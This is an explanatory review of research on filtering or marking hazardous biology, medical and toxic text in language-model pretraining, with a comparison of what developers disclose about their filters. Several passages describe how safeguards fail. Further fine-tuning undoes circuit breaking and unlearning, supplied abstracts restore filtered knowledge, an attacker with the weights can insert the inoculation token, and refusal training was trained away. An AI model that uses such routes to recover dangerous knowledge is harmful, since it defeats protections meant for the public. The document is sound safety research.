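An August 2025 press statement from the University of Oxford, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, describes the filter as removing "only the relevant materials", about 8% to 9% of the dataset. But those percentages are for the blocklist alone, and nearly nine in ten of the web documents it removed were irrelevant, according to Llama's labels. The paper says that its filters probably have high false-positive rates.

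### What the filtered models had learned

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Filtering made some of the corpora smaller, so the models trained on them made slightly more than one pass through the data to reach the same total. In one version, the researchers also replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

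Deep Ignorance measured proxy knowledge in two ways. One test used the 868 multiple-choice questions that at least one of three language models failed to guess from the options alone. The other hid the options and counted the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its choice among the four. This test used 1,076 of the benchmark's questions, because the others make sense only if the options are visible. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests and on the general exam MMLU.

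The paper's comparison of filters omits the results for the weakest filter. They appear on the download page for EleutherAI's unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. In this table, "strict" and "lenient" mean the blocklist followed by the classifier at that threshold.

| Web filter | Annealing filter | Options visible | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
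| Lenient | Lenient | 38.02% | 29.37% | 44.13% |
| Strict | Blocklist alone | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Blocklist alone | Strict | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Blocklist alone | Blocklist alone | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |

When the answer options were hidden, the four heavier filters lowered the score to 24–27%, so the models showed almost no proxy knowledge. The same filters removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown.

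These scores are too imprecise to rank the four heavier filters. With 868 questions, chance gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the researchers trained one model per filter. The difference between 34% and 37% could easily disappear in a second run. The drop from 43% is probably too large to disappear, and it occurred with every filter.

### Why the filtered models still beat guessing

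The filtered models scored 34% to 37% when they could see the answer options, but they may have done little more than pick the most plausible one. The researchers had removed only the questions that all three language models could guess from the options, so questions that one or two of them could guess remained. The published totals imply that those three models still got between 27% and 34% of the remaining questions right from the options alone.

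Such guesses can still depend on knowing some biology. On the questions that all three models could guess, the unfiltered model scored 73%, the model with the blocklist alone scored 49%, and the one with the strict classifier in annealing scored 57%. If the questions required only general test-taking tricks, such as choosing the longest answer, removing biology documents shouldn't have lowered the scores so much. Perhaps a model needs to be somewhat familiar with the vocabulary to notice which answer sounds right.

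An attempt to teach the models false biology supports the view that a higher score on WMDP-Bio does not always mean a model knows more true facts. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the labelled proxy papers with errors. Some versions contained plausible mistakes, and others were full of misplaced school biology. The researchers expected that adding these papers to the annealing mixture would make the filtered models even more ignorant, but it often raised their test scores. They suggest that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit weaknesses in the questions.

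Filtering might also have lowered the scores by removing many exam questions, leaving the filtered models less used to multiple choice. To test this, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 documents with multiple-choice questions, after applying the blocklist to those documents. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten, so lack of practice doesn't explain the result.

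### Where the models had picked up the knowledge

EleutherAI's published scores from before annealing show that the knowledge came mostly from the web corpus. With the options hidden, the unfiltered model scored 36.06% before annealing and 36.34% afterwards, so annealing added almost nothing that this test detects. The model trained on web text filtered with the blocklist scored 25.65% before annealing.

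This is surprising, since almost a quarter of the annealing mixture was academic papers, and the researchers had deliberately included more science than usual. One possible reason is that the papers in the mixture average fewer than 400 tokens, so most are probably only abstracts. The model may have learned more from longer scientific texts in the web corpus. With the options visible, annealing raised the unfiltered model's score from 38.25% to 42.97%, but the mixture also contained a lot of question-and-answer text, which may have improved its test-taking.

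These results don't mean that a developer can ignore the annealing mixture. Every model that trained on filtered web text and then went through annealing also had a filtered annealing mixture, so nobody tested what happens if a model trains on filtered web text and then on unfiltered papers.

### How much the lightest filter achieved

The lenient filter removed a ninth as many web documents as the blocklist alone, and about a fifth as many annealing documents. It still achieved about 60% of the drop that the blocklist produced in the score with hidden options, and about 65% with visible options. Removing the documents that the classifier was most confident about therefore lowered the scores far more per document, on average, than removing the rest of what the blocklist caught.

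The lenient filter left some knowledge behind. A score of 29.37% with hidden options is more than four points above guessing, which is unlikely to be chance. The classifier may have given low scores to some documents with proxy knowledge, particularly if they didn't look like scientific papers. Ordinary virology could also help a model answer the questions, in which case the heavier filters worked partly because they removed general knowledge of the field. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A better classifier would solve the first problem, but if the second explanation is right, a developer can't remove the proxy knowledge without losing some legitimate virology.

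The benchmarks show no sign that the lighter filter did less damage to other abilities than the heavier ones. The lenient model scored 44.13% on MMLU, within the range of the models with heavier filters, all of which lost less than two points compared with the unfiltered model. In a blog post about the study, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised by how little harm the filters did. They came to think that removing too little is a more common concern than removing too much.

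The tests in Deep Ignorance support the claim that filtering preserves general knowledge, but they weren't designed to detect the losses one would most expect. Deep Ignorance reports MMLU scores separately for subjects outside biology and for school and college biology, and leaves virology and medical genetics out of both groups. A low virology score would be hard to interpret because the subject overlaps with what the filtering was meant to remove. But without these scores, the published results don't show whether a filtered model can still explain how a vaccine works or what a hepatitis test measures. MMLU also wouldn't show whether a model knew less about the pandemic's effect on sports or oil prices.

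The model trained on blocklist-filtered web text and a strictly filtered annealing mixture averaged 57.88% on four general benchmarks, compared with 56.05% for the unfiltered model. This apparent gain also needs caution, because almost all of it came from LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word. LAMBADA scores were unstable in this experiment, with the unfiltered model's score falling from 63% to 47% during annealing. The two models' averages on the other three benchmarks were nearly the same.

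### Using information supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if it is in the prompt. To test this, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of labelled proxy papers. Each model answered the questions once without the abstract and once with it.

The filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but with them it scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered model still scored slightly higher because it could combine the abstract with what it had already learned.

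This matters because many language models can now search the web. Even if a developer removes a subject from the training text, the model could find a page about it while answering a question. The researchers point out that anyone with access to the search tool could also find the page without the model. That is true of simple facts, but the model might still help by explaining a difficult paper or connecting several papers.

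The test doesn't show how well a filtered model could do this. Claude was instructed to write questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract, so a model needed little more than reading comprehension to answer them. Real research requires judging which sources are relevant and noticing what they leave out. A model without background knowledge might be much worse at this, even if it can find an answer in a paragraph.

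The researchers found that circuit breaking, a post-training method, could partly fill this gap. It trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes text on an unwanted subject. Models with circuit breaking did poorly on the questions even when the abstract was in the prompt. Combining circuit breaking with filtering also lowered scores on WMDP-Bio with visible options to between 25% and 30%.

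Circuit breaking has its own weaknesses. It lowered one filtered model's MMLU score from 43.21% to 39.45%. It also quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same training did not raise the filtered models' scores. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models lasted through 300 million tokens of further training on the removed subject, although the filtered models learned some of it. None of the defences, alone or combined, held up when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied abstracts.

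A filtered model's ability to use supplied information can also be useful. A company that runs the model on its own computers could connect it to a restricted library of biology papers, but only for users it has checked. A vaccine researcher could then get help that the model can't give the general public. This restriction wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can supply whatever text they have.

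### Small models, English text and a substitute for dangerous knowledge

The unfiltered model had relatively little biothreat knowledge for filtering to remove. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their model reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments. On the 868 harder questions, it scored 43%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that Meta had trained on far more text, scored 65%, beating chance by more than twice as much. A filter that leaves a weak model near chance might still leave a stronger one with substantial knowledge.

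The main corpus and the classifier's training examples were in English. In text in other languages, English names for organisms and chemicals might still trigger the blocklist, but the classifier would be unreliable. A developer of a multilingual model would need labelled examples in each language, or evidence that the classifier works without them.

WMDP-Bio also tests only a proxy for the knowledge that developers want to remove. The experiment shows that researchers can make a model ignorant of a subject for which they have many labelled examples. They would probably have fewer examples of truly dangerous material, partly because few people could safely collect and share it.

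The researchers used the benchmark's definition of which biology a model should know rather than deciding this themselves, and they admit that drawing such a boundary is difficult. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that developers shouldn't make this decision alone. It recommends a joint process for deciding which kinds of biological data could most easily enable misuse, proposes a first classification, and says that restrictions should be narrow enough to leave most data easily accessible. A shared definition would make different developers' filters easier to compare, but borderline papers would be no easier to recognise in a web crawl.

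### Does filtering work better or worse in larger models?

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, so they couldn't say how the effect changes as models grow. A study of protein models gives some indication. These models are trained to predict hidden parts of a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) compared models trained with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

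The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins, and the gap grew with each increase in model size. They predicted hidden parts of other proteins about as well. Maiwald and colleagues also cite Roland and colleagues, who found that the gap also grows with size in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

In the protein study, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. On one of the tests with viral proteins, the filtered models gained about a third as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones. If language models behave similarly, a very large filtered model could know more about the removed subject than a small unfiltered one, even though filtering affects larger models more.

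The protein study also found that removing more data had diminishing returns. For models with 650 million parameters, Maiwald and colleagues compared a narrow filter, which removed 0.11% of the data, with a broad one, which removed 4.8%. The broad filter removed 42 times as much data, but the increase in loss on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. The lenient filter had a similar result in the language models, where the first 1% of web documents accounted for more than half of the effect.

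Filtering is easier with proteins because public databases record which organism each one comes from, so Maiwald and colleagues could remove viral proteins by looking up their labels. Their study also has limits. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all of the same design, and they measured general abilities with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

They also found that filtering alone is not a lasting safeguard for protein models. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, likewise reports that filtered knowledge can persist in biological models or return after release. It isn't clear how far this applies to language models, which learn from descriptions of biology and not from the sequences themselves. For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control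 access to the models or to the sensitive data.

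## Filtering or marking single words and sentences

The filter in Deep Ignorance deleted whole documents, which is how it came to remove articles on oil prices and college basketball. When a long, useful page contains one harmful passage, any document filter must either delete the page and lose the useful text, or keep it and let the model learn from the passage. A developer can avoid this choice by removing only the harmful words and sentences, or by leaving them in and marking them.

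### How common mixed documents are

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used a classifier to look for medical text in FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. It found no medical tokens in about 23% of documents, while 37% of documents were more than 10% medical. The other 40% or so contained a little medical text, which could be a single word or a paragraph. When they classified whole documents, they flagged 18% as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting those documents would remove about as much non-medical text as medical text, and would leave every medical passage in the other 82%.

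Toxic documents also mix harmful and harmless text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, collected about 212 million tokens of Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. Dolma's classifier scored 46% of that text as almost certainly harmless and only 16% as almost certainly toxic, with the rest in between.

The small amounts a document filter leaves behind can matter. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2's training documents were in English, but some quoted a few words of French. GPT-2's developers could still get some basic French out of the model.

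### Labelling and classifying tokens

Rathi and Radford were interested in dangerous capabilities but couldn't afford to train models large enough to have any, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to keep models from learning medicine without making them worse at biology. Their definition of medicine follows the topics of medical exams. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, and excludes public health, psychiatry and childcare.

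It is fairly easy to get labels for documents, but nobody has a large collection of web pages with a label on every word. Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They used an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 and proceeded in three steps:

1. They had one language model describe each feature and another decide which descriptions were medical. After they dropped unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.
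2. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above the mean).
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified.

The third step is there because they wanted to label all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

Running Gemma over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used 8.2 million of the labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs less. The classifier has to use the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. So they trained two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left, and fitted a linear probe to the models' combined activations. On web pages the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894. F1 combines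 precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. ModernBERT-Large, the model behind the classifier in Deep Ignorance, reached 0.812. Both figures measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain errors.

### Hiding a token or removing it

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering out a token during pretraining. With loss masking, the token stayed in the input as context for later words, but the model wasn't trained to predict it. With removal, they also replaced the token in the input with a placeholder.

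Masking keeps the text readable, but the model may learn something from the words it reads. Wang and colleagues trained a model on facts about invented authors and masked only the names. The model used an author's name in 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after ordinary training. It still answered 21% of the questions about the authors completely correctly, compared with 28% after ordinary training and 3.5% for a model that had never seen the texts. If a developer masked only the names of dangerous organisms in a paper, the model would probably rarely write the names but still learn what the rest of the paper says about them.

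### Token filtering compared with document filtering

To compare the filters directly, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models and varied how much each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. At any given level of damage to medical prediction, token filtering damaged biology prediction less.

They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. At the largest size, the unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the computation used to train the model with document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth of that used to train the model with token removal.

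The second number makes the difference in loss sound larger than it is. An unfiltered model's loss falls slowly as computation C increases, roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where α is small. If α were 0.05, for example, using 7,000 times less computation would raise the loss by about 56%, and using 30 times less would raise it by about 19%.

The estimate also seems to go beyond what Rathi and Radford measured. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold reduction corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest model they compared, which had 61 million. They probably extended the trend line to get there. The two filters also removed different text. Rathi and Radford set each classifier at the threshold with its best F1 score, and the document filter left a lot of medical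 text in documents on other subjects. The experiment at 521 million parameters is therefore better evidence than the estimate that smaller cuts are more precise.

The trend with size is more reliable than the exact numbers. With both kinds of filtering, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, as it also did for protein models. The filtered models still got better at medicine with size, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn from the few examples that a filter misses.

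On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored close to guessing. Their scores in subjects far from medicine did not drop noticeably, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. Their free-form answers to common health questions were much worse than the unfiltered model's. The paper reports a tenfold drop in correct answers in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

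A model that confidently gives such answers needs to learn to decline the question. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The token-filtered model then refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused an ordinary request. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

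Token removal was also the hardest to undo. The baseline was RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on a chosen subject. To bring the largest model back to normal on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as much further training after token removal as after RMU, compared with 3 times for masking and 1.5 times for document filtering.

In a test with masking, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, measured in computation. A developer who filters only the last stage of pretraining should therefore expect a much smaller effect.

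### The effect of label errors

Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random to test how much labelling mistakes matter. A few extra errors made the filter much less effective, and further errors had less and less effect. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, so a better one could improve the results a good deal.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, which catches more medical text but also more harmless text. When Rathi and Radford did this, the models got worse at everything, but larger models came closer to being bad at medicine and good at other subjects. Presumably the larger models could learn those subjects from the harmless text that was left.

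They also trained token classifiers on cruder labels, giving every token the label of its sentence or document. These classifiers were only slightly worse. This is encouraging for biothreat filtering because the labelled papers that came with WMDP-Bio have one label each, so a developer could perhaps train a token classifier on them without labelling any words.

Random filtering errors would probably harm the rest of the corpus less than the errors that real classifiers make. Random errors would remove a little of everything, and a model could learn the same things from the remaining text. Toxicity classifiers make many of their mistakes on particular dialects and on text about particular groups, so the losses fall on material that may already be scarce. Removing single words would not correct this.

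### Labelling toxic text in training

Instead of removing harmful text, a developer can label it during pretraining and use the labels later to control what the model writes.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put a special token before every sentence to mark it as good or bad, depending on its score from a toxicity classifier. They then started the model with the good token when generating text. The average toxicity score of that text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training. Labelling also gave a better combination of low toxicity and general ability than removing the most toxic documents. However, they labelled sentences but filtered whole documents, so the comparison doesn't show whether the advantage came from labelling or from working on single sentences. The models were also very small, at 124 million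 parameters.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used larger pieces of text and larger models. They cut a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective. About 4% of the samples scored 0.5 or higher. They labelled nine in ten of these as toxic and nine in ten of the samples that scored below 0.1 as non-toxic, and left the rest unlabelled. The most successful labels were plain sentences, such as a statement that a non-toxic post follows. For comparison, they trained models on a corpus in which they had replaced the toxic samples with harmless ones.

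Filtering lowered the probability of a toxic continuation by 17% on average, relative to ordinary training. Training with the labels lowered it by 61% when the prompt began with a non-toxic label, but by only about 7% without that label. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that a user could also request toxic text by starting the prompt with the toxic label.

Their filtered models were 2.5% better at recognising offensive text than the models with ordinary training, and the labelled ones were 1.3% better. When Prabhumoye and colleagues instead deleted whole toxic documents without replacing them, detection got 8% worse. This suggests that some of the damage other researchers have found came from the lost text rather than the lack of toxic examples, though the document experiment used only one small model.

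The labels may have been less accurate than they look. A sample of 2,000 tokens has around 8,000 characters. If Perspective's 501-character limit applied at the time, each label was based on only about the first sixteenth of a sample, and a sample with a toxic passage further down could have been labeled non-toxic.

Wang and colleagues directly tested masking on toxic text. They took a nearly finished Olmo-1B and trained it on its last 4 billion tokens, with the Reddit documents mixed in. One version was trained to predict all of the Reddit text. Another received the same text but was not trained to predict any sentence that might be toxic. They trained three models for each method, so the results are more dependable than most in this field.

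The masked version recognised toxic comments better than the one trained normally on the same text, and its own writing was much less toxic. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the improvement came from the toxic ones. Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the model for predicting toxic sentences. This worked too, but it made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, perhaps because toxic and harmless sentences are so similar in style.

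### Token Inoculation for dual-use science

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, oppose removing dangerous science at all. They argue that hazardous and benign biology share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect, so a filter will also remove material with legitimate uses. For the same reason, they argue, a model that only learns to refuse will also refuse harmless questions. A developer who filters must also retrain the model whenever the definition of "hazardous" changes. They propose that the model keep the knowledge but use it only after a special token that the company controls.

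Token Inoculation starts from a finished chat model and trains it further on 5,000 of the WMDP-Bio proxy papers and 10,000 general documents, with a special token in front of each hazardous sentence. It finds hazardous sentences by comparing each sentence with two sets of keywords, one about manipulating organisms and one about clinical medicine. It then fine-tunes the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token before the answer, 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no token, and about 7,000 ordinary examples. In normal use the token is absent, so the model should refuse hazardous questions.

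Lee and colleagues compared this with refusal training alone, DPO, and two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The MMLU column covers biology, virology and subjects outside science. The last column combines the drop on WMDP-Bio with the share of virology accuracy the model kept. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU subjects | Combined score |
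|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | – |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 0.83 |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.69 |
| DPO | 37.5% | 44.9% | 0.54 |
| NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% | 0.51 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% | 0.42 |

The score of 17.9% is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. It does not mean that the model lacks the knowledge, whereas a similar score would mean that for the filtered models in Deep Ignorance. Token Inoculation also had the highest combined score on the four other models, but the results were weaker. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 30.2% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and its MMLU score fell from 71.9% to 56.2%.

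When the 14-billion-parameter model had to write its own answers, it refused 88% of the WMDP-Bio questions. It also refused 30% of the ordinary virology questions, compared with 48% after refusal training alone. Marking therefore reduced the problem of shared vocabulary but did not solve it, and a 30% refusal rate would probably still lead virologists to look for another model.

The marks contributed only part of the benefit. With the same fine-tuning but no marked sentences, the combined score was 0.70, about as good as RMU. The score peaked when Lee and colleagues marked 40.5% of the sentences in the proxy papers, and fell when they marked more. The keyword method is crude, as they acknowledge. One sentence marked at the 40.5% setting explains which immune cells keep a common virus in check, which sounds like something from a textbook.

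Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with a model trained on filtered text, so their experiment doesn't test their objection to filtering. In their experiment, models that retained more of the hazardous answers were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 runs). By contrast, Rathi and Radford's model refused more accurately after losing its medical knowledge, but it only had to distinguish health questions from everyday requests. Lee and colleagues' models had to distinguish hazardous questions from others within biology, where ignorance is less useful. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models also had trouble with a narrower distinction, between neurology and infectious disease.

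The method protects only models that a company runs on its own computers. Users can't get the hazardous knowledge by typing the special token into a question, and the model refused slightly more often when they tried. But someone with the model's parameters could put the token at the start of the answer, as the company would, and get the knowledge back.

### Where finer cuts help

When someone can identify the harmful part of a document, filtering only that part removes less useful text than discarding the whole document. For example, if a court report quotes one insult, masking the quotation leaves the rest of the report for the model to learn from. The results on Reddit text suggest that the model would still learn to recognise the insult.

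Contempt expressed in polite words is harder to mask, because there may be no single word or sentence that carries it. The remark about the villager and the fork contains only harmless words, and in a longer text each sentence might seem harmless while the whole is demeaning. A filter that looks at smaller pieces would then have less evidence than one that reads the whole passage. This is an inference from how the methods work. Wang and colleagues chose what to mask with a classifier that scores one sentence at a time, and Prabhumoye and colleagues relied on Perspective, so neither study tested text whose harm lies in its tone. A better test would start with passages that human readers found contemptuous although no single sentence scored as toxic. Labels on whole passages might work better for such text than labels on words, if the labelers had read the whole passage.

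For biothreat material, filtering single words or sentences would probably help most with mixed texts such as textbooks, review articles and news reports. It would help less with specialised papers, where the unwanted knowledge runs through the whole text. Nobody has yet tested token filtering on biothreat material. Medicine made up a large part of Rathi and Radford's corpus, but probably less than 1% of web documents contain biothreat proxy knowledge. Even a low rate of false alarms could therefore remove more harmless words than harmful ones.

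## What AI developers say they filter out

Developers of commercial and open-weight models usually publish a technical report or model card describing how they built and tested the model. Most of these documents include only a sentence or two about safety filtering of the pretraining corpus. Anthropic published a much more detailed account of one experiment in August 2025.

### Anthropic's experiment on weapons information

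Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They compared several ways of finding it:

- a small language model that they fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with a prompt containing written rules about what counts as harmful
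- a pair of models, one of them specialised in harmful CBRN text, which flagged a document if the specialist predicted it much better than the ordinary model did
- fastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at words and pairs of words
- a list of names that call for extra caution, with each document scored by how densely they occur

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test these filters on, so they had Claude write some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio. Claude wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the written rules had the best F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small model, either alone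 or together with Sonnet or the list of names.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on unfiltered text and the other on filtered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models in a pair had the same number of training examples.

Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% with the small classifier alone and a threshold of 0.939. Guessing scores 25%, so the advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the true reduction could be from about 22% to 44%. Chen and colleagues also seem to have picked the filter and the threshold after seeing results on the same tests, which tends to make a result look somewhat better than it is.

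Scores for general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose and code did not drop significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. When the filter was too strict, it mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology.

The unfiltered model did only slightly better than guessing, so there was little knowledge for the filter to remove. The reduction was similar to that from the heavier filters in Deep Ignorance when the answer options were visible, although the tests differ.

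Chen and colleagues' most useful finding may be that combining the small classifier with Sonnet failed. The filtered models did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered ones. Sonnet had been the best classifier on the synthetic documents, but those were Claude's answers to exam questions, and real web pages look different. A high F1 score on test documents chosen for convenience therefore doesn't show that a filter will reduce a model's knowledge of the filtered subject.

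Chen and colleagues don't say what share of documents they removed, and they describe their models only as medium-sized. They also don't say whether Anthropic filters the training data of its commercial models this way.

### Statements about released models

Much less information is available about models that people actually use. The table sorts what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (which released its first open-weight model in 2026) say about their pretraining filters. "Not named" means the developer either doesn't mention the subject or uses only a general phrase such as "harmful content".

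| Model | Weapons-related science | Sexual content | Hate and abuse | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Filtered | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | Not named | Filtered | Possibly filtered | Reduced |
| Gemma 3 (Google, 2025) | Not named | Probably filtered | Probably filtered | Partly removed |
| Gemma 4 (Google, 2026) | Not named | Probably filtered | Probably filtered | Partly removed |
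| Beam (Reflection AI, 2026) | Left for later | Removed | Left for later | Removed |

### Weapons-related science

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models. OpenAI filtered their training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. The card doesn't explain how those filters work or how much they removed.

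Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To test the effect, they compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same cuts. The two are about equally good at general science and mathematics questions, so gpt-oss should have been worse at biology if the cuts had worked. The researchers found no such gap after training both models to stop refusing. They conclude that the filtering brought no "easy wins", but also that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

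This is weak evidence against filtering. If a hundred papers contain a fact and a developer drops half of them at random, the model can still learn it from the other fifty. Deep Ignorance instead removed documents by subject. The two OpenAI models may also differ in other ways that affect their performance in biology. The comparison tests the effect of halving the datasets, not the effect of the CBRN filters, which OpenAI may have used for both models.

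Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) does not mention a filter for weapons-related science. Google tested the finished models with multiple-choice questions and judged their knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics to be low, but the report gives no scores and no comparison with an unfiltered model. The low result could come from an unreported filter, from the models' modest size (27 billion parameters at most) or from difficult questions.

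Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters and no filter aimed at weapons-related science. Reflection says only that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". Common quality rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in its mathematics, code and science web collections, so Reflection wrote separate rules for those collections to keep technical text. Science and other technical subjects make up 24% of Beam's training tokens, and the model was trained on that text about twice on average. Biothreat proxy knowledge is likely to be in this kind of material.

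Reflection rates Beam's biological weapons risk as "Limited", meaning that the model doesn't materially add to the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The rating covers only the finished model, so it would not show whether filtering could have lowered the risk further.

Developers of specialised biology models are more specific. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi), and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. The ESM3-open developers also found that this made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but only slightly worse for other proteins.

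TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes two of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, as the same underlying model, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, mainly to organisations it has verified. If the underlying model is the same, the difference in how they handle biology can't come from the pretraining corpus. Anthropic must therefore be relying on later safeguards for at least some sensitive biology, though it could still have filtered out a narrower set of weapons documents.

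### Sexual content and personal data

Reflection removed "not safe for work" content from Beam's corpus and deleted sensitive personal data throughout. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says it reduces personal information and uses safety classifiers and its Moderation API to keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. The Moderation API also has categories for hate and harassment, so OpenAI may filter those too.

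Blocklists for removing sexual content can contain millions of entries. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) mentions one list of 13 million unsafe domains and another of 4.6 million addresses for filtering out spam and adult pages.

Google has published a related test only for personal data. It gave Gemma 3 models 50-token passages from their training data and checked whether the models continued them word for word or nearly so. An automatic detector found no personal information in the continuations that matched. But the models rarely reproduced long passages of any kind, so the result doesn't show how much personal data the filter had removed.

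### Hate and abuse

Google is the clearest about filtering abusive text before training. For the first Gemma models, it used hand-written rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text (*Gemma*, 2024), and it used the same techniques for the next generation (*Gemma 2*, 2024). For Gemma 3, it reports "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data. That filter probably covers hate speech, harassment and sexually explicit content, since Google lists them among the outputs it wants to prevent, but it doesn't say so directly.

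Google says it filters the corpus to make harmful output less likely from "our pre-trained and fine-tuned checkpoints". It releases Gemma in both forms, and people who download the pretrained version get a model without the later safety training, so the corpus filter is their main protection against abusive output. Google also removes toxic answers from the examples it uses in post-training.

Google has also tried marking toxic text. Chen and colleagues cite its earlier model PaLM 2 as an example, and object that a model trained this way still learns the harmful material.

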